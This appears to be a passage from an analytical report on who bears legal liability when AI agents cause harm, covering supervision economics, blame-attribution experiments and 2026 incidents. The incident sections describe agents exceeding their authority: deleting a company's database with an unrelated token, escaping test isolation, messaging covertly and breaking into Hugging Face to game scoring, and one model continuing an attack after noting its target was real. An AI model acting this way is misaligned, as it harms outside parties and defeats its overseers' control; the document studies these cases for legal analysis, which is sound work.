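The last row matters most. The copyright line can leave a picture of a cat with no author because nobody is harmed if the public may copy it. The wholesaler, by contrast, has a $30,000 repair bill. The British Act avoids a similar gap by allowing the immunity only where there is a responsible company.

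Agents also lack an agreed standard of good behaviour. A car has one main job, the Highway Code describes how to do it, and there are long records of how often human drivers crash. The British government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that self-driving cars should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It cites research by the company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel. But the London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that results from American cities will carry over to London's streets. The comparison is much harder to make for an agent with a browser, because nobody knows how often careful and competent people doing the same work, such as purchasing clerks, break rules by, for example, guessing passwords.

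The British approach might therefore work for an agent with a narrow job. A regulator could authorise a purchasing agent for orders under $500 from approved suppliers and make a named provider responsible for how it handles them. The manager would lose the protection by disabling the spending limit or ignoring a request for approval. The scheme would not resolve the most troublesome disputes, such as those over the five-year contract and the break-in, because they fall outside the authorised job.

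### How an excuse changes supervision

In economists' principal-agent model of delegation, a principal gives a task to an agent who may have different aims and usually knows more about what is happening. The principal can respond by choosing the agent carefully, watching it, and rewarding or punishing it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that rewards and punishments are hard to use on an AI agent, because the principal would have to know what motivates it. Supervision and technical limits therefore matter more than they do for human staff.

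Vicarious liability makes economic sense in this model because an employee who causes $30,000 of damage often cannot pay for it. If only the employee were liable, the employer would save money by supervising less and leave strangers to bear the cost. Making the employer pay gives it a reason to prevent the harm. An AI agent has no money, so the argument is at least as strong for AI agents as for employees.

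Suppose that supervising an agent costs its operator $15 per task and reduces the expected harm to outsiders from $40 to $10. Supervision is worthwhile for society because it lowers the total cost from $40 to $25. The table shows what the operator pays if the law excuses it for unsupervised acts because they were autonomous, and what it pays if it is always liable.

| Operator's choice | Total cost to everyone | Operator's cost if autonomy excuses it | Operator's cost if it is always liable |
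|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Do not supervise | $40 | $0 | $40 |

If an agent's autonomy excuses its operator from liability, the operator stops supervising. When supervision costs $25 a task and would prevent $40 of harm to outsiders, society loses $15 a task, or $75,000 a year at 5,000 tasks. The excuse also gives operators a reason to make their agents more autonomous. If the law released any operator that approved fewer than a fifth of its agent's actions, a company that approved a quarter of them could escape liability by removing a few approval steps.

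A negligence rule could also get the operator to supervise. Spending $15 to prevent $30 of expected harm is a reasonable precaution, so an operator that didn't would be careless and have to pay. But a court would need to know these figures, at least roughly. Under a rule that the operator always pays, the court only has to establish that the agent caused the harm and how large the harm was. The operator can compare the cost of supervision with the expected harm itself.

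Now suppose that supervision costs $35, perhaps because the agent works so fast that a person needs an hour to check what it did in a minute. Supervising brings the total to $45, which is more than the total without supervision. An operator that is always liable will rightly choose not to supervise. Under a negligence rule, the operator will not supervise either, but it will not pay for the harm because it was not careless.

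All three rules now lead to the same amount of supervision, but they still differ in which tasks they encourage operators to delegate. Suppose the task is worth $30 to the operator and the expected harm to outsiders is $40. An operator that has to pay for the harm will not give the task to the agent, but one that pays nothing will, gaining $30 while outsiders lose $40. As agents become faster and harder to check, this effect is likely to become a more important reason for holding operators liable, because liability can discourage people from delegating tasks that do more harm than good even though it cannot make supervision cheaper.

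### Vague instructions and unfinished ones

The figures above assume that the operator wants no harm and just dislikes paying for supervision. But some operators may prefer not to know how their agent gets results. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine and could instruct it in one of three ways:

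- Some wrote explicit rules for what to report after each roll, and about 75% of them were honest.
- Some chose the example data from which the machine would learn, and fewer of them were honest.
- Some set a dial between accuracy and profit, and only 12% to 16% of them chose full accuracy.

People requested cheating more often when their instructions were less explicit, such as when they could turn a dial towards profit instead of writing a rule that spelled out the lie. This held whether or not they had chosen to delegate. In further experiments with written instructions, language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out requests for outright cheating. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

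Participants stood to gain only a few coins by misreporting a die roll, far less than is at stake when an agent damages a database, and they faced no risk of a lawsuit. Still, the results count against any cut-off that releases operators whose instructions were too vague to cover the act. Such a rule would reward the kind of instruction associated with the most cheating in these experiments. A manager who says only "keep costs down" may be leaving the details to the agent in good faith, or may be hoping for savings without wanting to know how the agent found them.

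Nobody can write instructions that cover everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract. Contracts leave things out because the parties cannot foresee every situation, writing everything down costs too much, and courts cannot check whether some promises were kept. The objectives people give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons.

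Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its objective concerns vases. A human worker would walk around the vase without being told, understanding that the job includes not breaking the employer's things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that aligned AI systems will need some ability to recognise and apply such unwritten terms.

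This suggests a way to divide responsibility for a gap in the instructions. Some missing terms are the same for every customer, such as the rule against breaking into other people's computers. The developer can train a model to follow that rule once, which is much easier than having thousands of office managers each remember to write it down. Other terms depend on the customer. Only the office company knows it dislikes contracts longer than a year, so it makes sense for the company to pay for leaving that out. On this reasoning, the company has a better case for making the developer pay for the break-in than for the toner contract.

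### When the operator cannot control the agent

The economic case for making operators pay weakens if they have no useful way to prevent the harm. A company with its own engineers can restrict an agent's browser, test the agent on risky sites and read its logs. A pensioner who uses a shopping assistant on a phone is also an operator, but may be unable to do any of these things, and the provider can change the assistant overnight. Making the pensioner pay for a break-in would not make the next one less likely, and it would be unfair, because the pensioner had no real choice about how the assistant worked.

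Gabison and Xian connect this to the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. They note that users may be unable to tell whether an agent has a defect, or to fix one they find. This is an argument for treating an agent's failures as product defects, so that the maker pays.

Making operators pay for everything could also weaken developers' incentives to make agents safer. With the original figures, suppose the developer could add a safeguard for $5 per task that reduced the expected harm without supervision from $40 to $12. The total cost would be $17, compared with $25 if the operator supervised. A liable operator would pay $5 more for the safer agent, since its own costs would fall from $25 to $12. But if operators cannot tell safe agents from dangerous ones, they will buy the cheaper agent, and a developer that adds the safeguard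 will lose customers to one that doesn't.

Under the opposite rule, the developer would pay for everything and so would add the safeguard, but the office company could give the agent an unrestricted browser and the company's passwords at no risk to itself. Gabison and Xian add that providers cannot anticipate how customers will use their agents and so may refuse to accept a risk they cannot measure. They suggest that the two sides divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable by default.

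A bank can negotiate such a contract, but an office of forty people will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms, which may pass all the risk back to the office. A private agreement also should not bind the wholesaler, which never signed it. The fairest arrangement is probably to let the injured party claim from either the operator or the provider, and let those two settle their shares afterwards. The law could exempt a consumer who has no control over the agent, as long as it made the provider liable instead.

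A cut-off would therefore be defensible only if the operator had no practical way to prevent this kind of act, and someone else was already responsible for it and able to pay. High autonomy may be evidence that the operator could not prevent the act, but it is weak evidence if the operator chose that autonomy. It has no bearing on whether someone else is responsible and able to pay.

### Who could pay instead

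If the office company met the first condition, the wholesaler would still need someone to pay the $30,000. The main options differ in who would pay and in how the claim could fail even if the court were willing to allow it.

| Arrangement | Who pays the wholesaler | How the wholesaler could go unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Developer liability | The company that trained the model | The developer is bankrupt, abroad or impossible to identify |
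| Compulsory insurance | The operator's or provider's insurer | Nobody bought a policy, or the policy excludes the act |
| A registered agent with assets | A fund that belongs to the agent's own legal entity | The fund holds less than $30,000 |
| Personhood for an agent with no owner | The agent, from its money or equipment | There is nothing worth seizing |

Developer liability puts the cost on the party best placed to change the model. It suits failures that come from the model itself, such as a general tendency to guess passwords, but is a poor fit when the operator caused the harm by disabling a safeguard. It may also be of little use if anyone can download and modify the model, since the original developer may have had no contact with the operator and no way to stop it from removing the safeguards.

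Insurance can compensate the victim before anyone settles who was at fault. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the injured person first, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A similar rule for agents would let the wholesaler repair its database while the office company, the provider and the developer argued about the log.

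Insurance can also preserve the incentive to supervise, if the insurer can see what the operator does. With the original figures, an insurer would save an average of $30 per task when the operator supervised, so it could offer a discount of up to $30 for supervision that costs $15. If it charged everyone the same premium, operators would stop supervising, just as they would if autonomy excused them. This insurance would also be harder to price than car insurance, because car accidents mostly happen independently, while a flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers in the same week.

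Registration could mean only recording which person stands behind each agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this "thin" identity and compares it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. The paper argues that this won't be enough once agents work in large groups with little human supervision. In its opening example, a household assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection and consults other companies' agents. Months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to use that network.

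One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, which its managing AI could share with other agents for limited purposes. A court could then trace any certified action to the A-corp and its human owners. The owners could be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise, the claim would be against the A-corp's assets.

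Arbel and colleagues expect that making A-corps pay damages would improve the agents' behaviour as well as compensate their victims. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and paying damages would leave an A-corp with less of both. Its managing agents, whether or not they were conscious, would therefore have a reason to avoid causing harm and to give the certificate only to agents that shared their aims. A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of money.

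The A-corp proposal does require agents to care about the future of the company they run. An agent that exists for one afternoon to find cheap toner has no obvious reason to care whether a court fines its A-corp a year later. The owners may also keep the A-corp underfunded. If the office company put $5,000 into an A-corp and let it do the purchasing, the wholesaler could recover at most $5,000 from it. To get the rest, the wholesaler would have to prove that the owners could have prevented the break-in. With so little to lose, the owners would have almost as much reason to stop supervising the agent as if its autonomy excused them. A minimum fund or compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, but then the wholesaler's protection would come more from the fund or policy than from the agent's legal status.

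Personhood can also apply to an agent with no owner. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for some robots. Leibo and colleagues argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI agent could be sued and penalized without having a vote or being conscious. Their model is maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship itself. If the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies and does not appear, the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court might similarly take an agent's money or order someone to shut down its software.

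The comparison works only if the agent has something valuable that a court can reach. A ship is valuable and has to enter port, but software can run on rented servers in several countries, and seizing one copy leaves the others running. Personhood could still be useful for an agent that is still running after its owner is gone and has money in an account, since there may be nobody else to sue. The office agent has an operator, a provider and a developer, all easier to find than the agent and better able to pay. Making it a legal person would add a fourth defendant with no money to pay the wholesaler, and the other three could try to shift the blame to it.

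## Comparing the tests with how people assign cause and blame

If the wholesaler sued the office company in an American court, a jury might decide whether the company caused the damage and its share of the fault. Jurors receive instructions on the law, but Carro and Lagnado note that decisions about legal causation often rest on the common-sense intuitions people use outside court. A standard that departs far from those intuitions is likely to meet resistance.

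Those intuitions cannot settle what the standard should be. A survey might show that most people would excuse an operator whose agent acted on its own, but it would not show that the excuse is fair or that it would protect the next wholesaler. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, accept that moral conclusions need reasons, and that facts about people's behaviour can inform those reasons but not replace them.

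### Who chose to hack the bank

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with British and American participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In their bank-hacking story, the user is Henry Brown, and the hack causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party. Because each party had its own scale, participants could blame both Brown and the AI heavily.

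In Study 1, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that it had decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. When they explained their ratings, they mentioned intent and foreseeability more often (26% of responses) than autonomy (20%).

Study 2 varied how much Brown had left to the AI.

| What Brown told the AI | What the AI chose | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
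|---|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking the bank | Neither goal nor means | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| To make money | The means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Only that he wanted funds for a political campaign | The goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Blame shifts when the AI chooses the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no measurable difference, although a study with groups of this size could have missed a difference of about 12 points. The paper reports recruiting 159 people but analysing groups of 54, 56 and 52, a total of 162. Three extra people could not produce a fall of 37 points, but the discrepancy means the decimals are not very reliable.

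A more serious problem is that Brown's conduct changes between the first two versions. In the first, the story calls him "malicious" and he orders a crime, while in the second he makes an innocent request. His lower score in the second may reflect his innocence more than the AI's independence. The AI's higher score is better evidence that autonomy matters, because the AI carried out the same hack in both versions.

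Study 3 swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. One version had 78 participants and the other had 82. The table compares their blame ratings with those from Study 2.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked the bank | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking the bank | Brown | The AI | 87 | 47 |
| Make money by hacking the bank | The AI | Brown | 57 | 87 |
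| Make money | Brown | The AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money | The AI | Brown | 26 | 94 |

Being ordered to hack the bank reduced blame for the AI much more than for the human, Brown. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this was because people see a human as freer to refuse. Participants also blamed Brown more than the AI when each had chosen to hack the bank without an order. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants also blamed a robot less than a person or a group for the same harmful decision. These results are a reason to doubt that jurors would naturally treat an AI agent like an employee, as some legal proposals do.

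### Adding a developer and dividing the machine

Real incidents involve more parties than a user and an AI. In one version of Study 4, Brown again asked only for money, then went grocery shopping while the AI worked, and the developer had not done adequate security testing. Study 5 had no developer but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Each study analysed about 160 people, half of them in the versions shown here.

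| Parties in the story, when Brown asked only for money | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and the AI (Study 2) | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| Brown, the AI and a careless developer (Study 4) | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Brown and an AI in two parts (Study 5) | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool | Not in the story |

The developer received the most blame in Study 4, and Brown's blame score fell even though he had now left the AI unsupervised. The AI's score did not change significantly. Because the developer had been careless, the study doesn't show that people would blame a careful one.

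The developer's presence also affected how likely participants thought the losses would have been without Brown. Courts ask a similar question under the "but-for" test, which treats a defendant's act as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. Participants put the likelihood at 41 out of 100 in Study 2 and 57 in Study 4. On average, the Study 4 figure would mean that Brown was not a but-for cause, even though the developer's carelessness did not make Brown's request any less necessary.

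Study 5 is even harder to defend as a guide to law. Brown acted as before, and every agent has a model and some means of acting, but naming these two parts cut the blame he received by almost half. Participants also blamed the tool more than the model, although the model had directed the tool to hack the accounts. If this effect carries over to trials, an operator's lawyer could reduce the operator's blame by describing the agent's components separately. However, the comparison is between separately recruited groups, and participants in Studies 4 and 5 were on average about eight years older than those in Study 2.

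### Robots and the people in charge of them

Experiments with robots also show that people blame a robot more when it acts autonomously. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an early experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave more blame and credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour had not directly contributed to the task.

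According to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019), Furlough, Stokes and Gillan showed 164 people stories about workplace accidents. NC State, Gillan's university, overstates how far blame shifted to the robot in saying that participants usually blamed it if they had read that it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention* summarises the same research and reports that the autonomous robot still received less blame than the human.

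Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested whether people who blame a machine more blame the people in charge less. They wrote 24 accident stories and called the equipment either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine", changing nothing else. Among 145 participants, the robot label raised blame for the equipment by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Blame for the manager responsible for safety barely changed.

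In another experiment, 282 people read about a military robot that opened fire during a raid in which a girl was fatally wounded. Participants blamed a more sophisticated robot more than a simpler one (3.53 against 2.95). The commanding officer's blame score was about 5.0 in both cases, and the technical operator's did not change significantly.

Blame for Brown fell by 37 points in Study 2, but blame for the manager and the officer did not fall. This is probably because Brown did something different in each version, while the manager and the officer had the same duties throughout. If so, autonomy increases the blame people assign to the machine, but the blame they assign to a person depends mostly on that person's own conduct. That would also explain why Brown's score stayed at 49 when the AI chose the goal as well.

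*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) complicates this explanation. In three studies with 628 participants, blame depended on who had broken a norm, whether human or machine. But in the third study, blaming one reduced blame for the other. The humans and machines in these studies acted independently, whereas a safety manager is supposed to prevent the machine's mistakes. A mistake by the machine may therefore be evidence against the manager as well as another explanation for the outcome.

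It is also uncertain whether autonomy itself drives these judgments. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) tested whether people decide how much to blame an AI mainly by how far they think its programming constrains it, and did not find that they do. Autonomy could still matter in other ways.

### Human and automated drivers

Studies of cars seem to conflict on whether people are harsher on machines than on humans. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, found that people blamed the machine less than the human for some crashes in which the two shared control.

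The difference probably comes from who else people could blame. Franklin and colleagues compared an automated car with a human driving a car. Awad and colleagues gave each car a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. When only one of them made the mistake that killed a pedestrian, people blamed a machine about as much as a human. When both made mistakes, the human received 17 points more blame than the machine in one study and 13 more in another. There was no such gap in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

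Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that national safety rules might work better than lawsuits. The same could happen with an agent whose operator has an approval button. If the agent proposes a harmful action and a manager clicks "approve" without reading it, both have made a mistake, but jurors may focus their blame on the manager.

People may blame a manager for an AI agent's action even if the manager had little real chance to stop it. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants accepted that automation made the driver less able to intervene, but still mainly blamed the driver. Earlier research cited in the paper found that blame moved to the vehicle or its maker if the driver had no means of overriding the vehicle, such as a steering wheel or pedals. An approval button may therefore lead people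 to blame the operator, even if no one could use it effectively.

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey in which responsibility also did not shift steadily away from the human as the robot gained autonomy. When the surgeon made the decisions, 48.9% of answers held the surgeon responsible. When a robot malfunctioned while carrying out a surgeon's plan, 63.4% chose the manufacturer. But when the robot made most or all of the decisions, the surgeon was again the most common choice, at 39.5%. The type of accident changed along with the robot's autonomy, so the survey cannot separate their effects.

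### Delegating a harmful choice

People could shift blame by delegating long before AI agents existed. Feier and colleagues cite experiments by Fischbacher and others in which people who delegated a decision passed much of the blame to the delegate. Later work found the same effect even when the delegate was effectively powerless, or when delegating had already ruled out a fair outcome. Delegators can also choose someone who will do what they would rather not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people tended to pick the agents who would give away the least money.

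Feier and colleagues tested whether delegating to a machine reduces blame even more than delegating to a person. Participants solved puzzles, then chose whether to rely on their own results or delegate the task. Some could delegate to another participant and others to an algorithm that performed as well as the participants. Failure cost a third person real money, and that person could then cut the delegator's pay. They cut it less when a machine had failed than when a person had. Participants apparently didn't expect this, since they were no more willing to delegate to a machine than to a person.

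Machines don't always take more of the blame than people do. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), decision-makers followed advice to act selfishly, and observers shifted only slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (averages of 37.8 and 35.7). The result may not apply to AI agents that make the final decision themselves, since an adviser leaves it to someone else.

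The experiment by Feier and colleagues is the more relevant of the two for an operator. Together with the Köbis experiments, in which people cheated more when acting through machines, it suggests that ordinary people would judge operators most leniently where the temptation to misuse an agent is greatest.

### From ratings to verdicts

A juror dividing legal fault may answer differently from someone rating blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 American participants a simplified legal test of fault, then asked them to divide 100% of the fault in two of four stories.

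One story closely resembles the office cases. In it, a restaurant owner shares a server with a neighbour's electronics shop. The owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix the restaurant's slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes old files without asking. Most of them are the neighbour's, and losing them costs the neighbour $100,000. The neighbour had ignored two emails recommending backups.

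The agent chose the means, but only 37% of answers to this story assigned it any fault. This result probably differs from Carro and Lagnado's ratings because these participants had studied a legal test, any fault they gave the AI had to come from someone else's share, and the neighbour had been careless too.

Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In a story about a leaked manuscript, three participants who had first given identical answers reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways.

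| | Victim | AI company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first, with 15% for the AI | 10% | 40% | 35% |
| One participant afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Another participant afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The remaining participant afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If a court deducted the victim's share from a $100,000 loss, the victim would recover $90,000 under the first revised answer and $75,000 under the last. Across all four stories, 97 answers had blamed the AI, and 73% of them moved at least some of its share to the user or the victim. Much of that was rescaling, as in the 12%, 47% and 41% answer. After allowing for rescaling, 27% still moved extra fault to the user or the victim.

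California's AB 316 similarly stops defendants from blaming the AI itself, but jurors must still decide whom to blame instead. In the break-in case, they might partly blame the wholesaler for having an easily guessed password.

The law and lay judgment differ when the agent chooses the means. Most people in Carro and Lagnado's experiments then saw the AI as the main culprit. In law, that choice does not by itself free the operator of responsibility, since leaving the method to someone else is a normal reason to delegate. Nguyen and colleagues, like Schneier, support the legal position by comparing AI with human staff.

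The disagreement is limited, because Brown's blame rating was still about 50 out of 100 when the AI chose to hack the bank. A court can hold an operator liable without finding that the operator was the main cause. But when jurors divide fault into percentages, the agent's independence could reduce the operator's share even though the operator was just as careless.

Brown's 50 is not a sound basis for predicting the size of that reduction, because it comes from one bank-hacking story told to online participants in two countries, who heard no evidence or argument and did not deliberate. A court can also ask jurors whether the operator took reasonable precautions before asking them who was to blame. Dawtry and Callan's results suggest that people's answers would depend little on how autonomous the agent seemed.

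## Applying the tests to real incidents

In three incidents in 2026, agents damaged or broke into computer systems that nobody had meant them to touch. The companies involved have published enough to answer the same questions about each incident: who is asking and why, what the operator permitted, what it could have expected, and whose goal the act served. No court issued any of the verdicts below.

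### A coding agent deletes a company's data

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command. PocketOS was the operator, and Cursor's maker was the provider. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A fourth company, Railway, hosted the data.

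An AI agent was doing a routine job for PocketOS in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system used for testing. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent's login details did not match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of asking for help. It used a token, a kind of password for programs, from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*. The volume also held the recent backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, though PocketOS eventually got its data back.

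A car rental firm that lost bookings would claim against PocketOS under its contract with the company. If PocketOS promised a working service, it probably matters little whether a person or an agent broke it. Attribution matters more if PocketOS tries to recover its own losses from Railway or Cursor, because both can reply that PocketOS's agent did the damage with PocketOS's token.

| Test | What is known | What the logs would have to show | What would change the verdict |
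|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nobody asked for a deletion, but the token allowed it | Whether the agent had received a rule against destructive commands, and who wrote it | If the agent had got round a block, PocketOS would have a stronger claim against Cursor |
| Foreseeability | PocketOS did not know what the token could do | What Railway had told its customers about tokens | If Railway had described the token as limited, more of the fault would be Railway's |
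| Goal | The agent was trying to clear an error in its task | What the agent wrote before the deletion | If the deletion had nothing to do with the error, the agent may have substituted a goal |

On the known facts, the deletion was PocketOS's act. The agent used a method nobody had authorised, but it was pursuing the goal PocketOS had set. Although the token's power was a surprise, any software company should foresee that it could lose a database and guard against that, for example by keeping a recent backup elsewhere.

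PocketOS might not have to bear the whole loss. Railway's system let one command destroy both the data and the backups, and Cursor's agent used a credential from outside its task. A court could find Railway and Cursor each partly at fault.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the usual safeguards to see what its models could do. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, played a smaller part.

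OpenAI let outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine about 1,300 of the agents' logs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

For compensation, the operator is easy to identify. OpenAI trained the models, chose the safeguards, set the tasks and ran the agents, so it was operator, provider and developer at once. Hugging Face might still have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but it would not have to work out which of several companies to sue. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) wrote of the year's break-ins that "no one can yet say who is liable", which overstates the difficulty in this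 case.

The agents clearly went beyond their instructions, which were to attack one target through one specified flaw. One of them wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Exceeding those instructions does not release OpenAI from liability for harm, because even an employee's disobedience does not by itself release an employer.

OpenAI also had warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The main ones in OpenAI's own account are:

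- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal software store. They took it offline and blocked the route the agents had used.
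- On 7 July, the tests resumed. The agents soon found another way out.

OpenAI had to foresee only this kind of harm, not an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Isolation exists to prevent agents from escaping a hacking test and attacking outsiders, and by 7 July OpenAI had evidence that its isolation had failed.

The agents' goal is harder to establish. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This suggests that most agents turned to cheating because they could not pass honestly.

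The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and estimated that about 60% were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it, and that about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

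On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score, which was worthless to OpenAI if they got it by cheating. OpenAI could argue that the agents had replaced its goal with their own. But it also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting answers by forbidden methods, and that this behaviour had increased during training. Even if the argument excused OpenAI as the operator, these findings would implicate it as the developer.

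Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent with much of its computing budget left decided to end its run early, writing "Sacrifice rational". Pursuing its own score does not easily explain that decision. OpenAI suspects that its models got the habit of collaborating from being trained to work in teams.

| Test | What is known | What the logs would have to show | What would change the verdict |
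|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The task named one target and one method | Whether any person had approved a wider search | If a researcher had approved the attack, it would clearly be OpenAI's act and might be a crime |
| Foreseeability | Staff had seen agents escape before | What the people who approved the restart on 7 July knew | If there had been no earlier escape, OpenAI could better argue that it took reasonable care |
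| Goal | Most agents wanted a passing score | Whether agents with solvable tasks joined for the same reasons | If an agent had already passed and still attacked, a separate goal would be more likely |

Showing that anyone committed a crime is much harder. The federal hacking statute requires intentional access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Although a prosecutor in a case involving several companies can ask which company knew what the agent would do, here the question would be which employees knew. The on-call staff had seen the agents' messages in June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp their significance. Some American courts combine what different employees knew, but they are more reluctant to attribute to a company an intention that no single employee had.

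### Anthropic's models and a simulation that was real

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise that required them to break into a fictional company's computer and find a piece of secret information. Irregular, an outside firm, had supplied the test environments.

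Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did have access. Three models reached real systems, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually wrote that the system was real, but it carried on.
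- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them. It later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Here the operator had asked for an attack and set no limits on where to look for the flag. Suppose a film company hires someone to break into houses on a set, but wrongly tells them that a neighbour's house is part of the set. The break-in next door counts as the film company's act, because the worker relied on what the company said.

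That reasoning gets weaker once the worker sees a family eating dinner. If a court applied the rule on actual authority to Opus 4.7, it might find that the early steps of a run were authorised but the later ones were not, because the model no longer had reason to think the target was fictional. Anthropic could still be liable for the later steps, since it had sent the model to attack a target without making sure the target was fictional.

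| Test | What is known | What the logs would have to show | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt called for an attack and set no limits on where to look | When each model first wrote that its target was real | If the prompt had listed the permitted targets, every outside attack would be unauthorised |
| Foreseeability | Neither company knew that the machines were online | Who was supposed to check the connection, and what each company had told the other | If Irregular had warned Anthropic about the connection, more of the fault would be Anthropic's |
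| Goal | The models kept looking for the flag they had been told to find | Whether they took anything that was no use for finding it | If a model had gone on collecting data after finding the flag, it might have had another goal |

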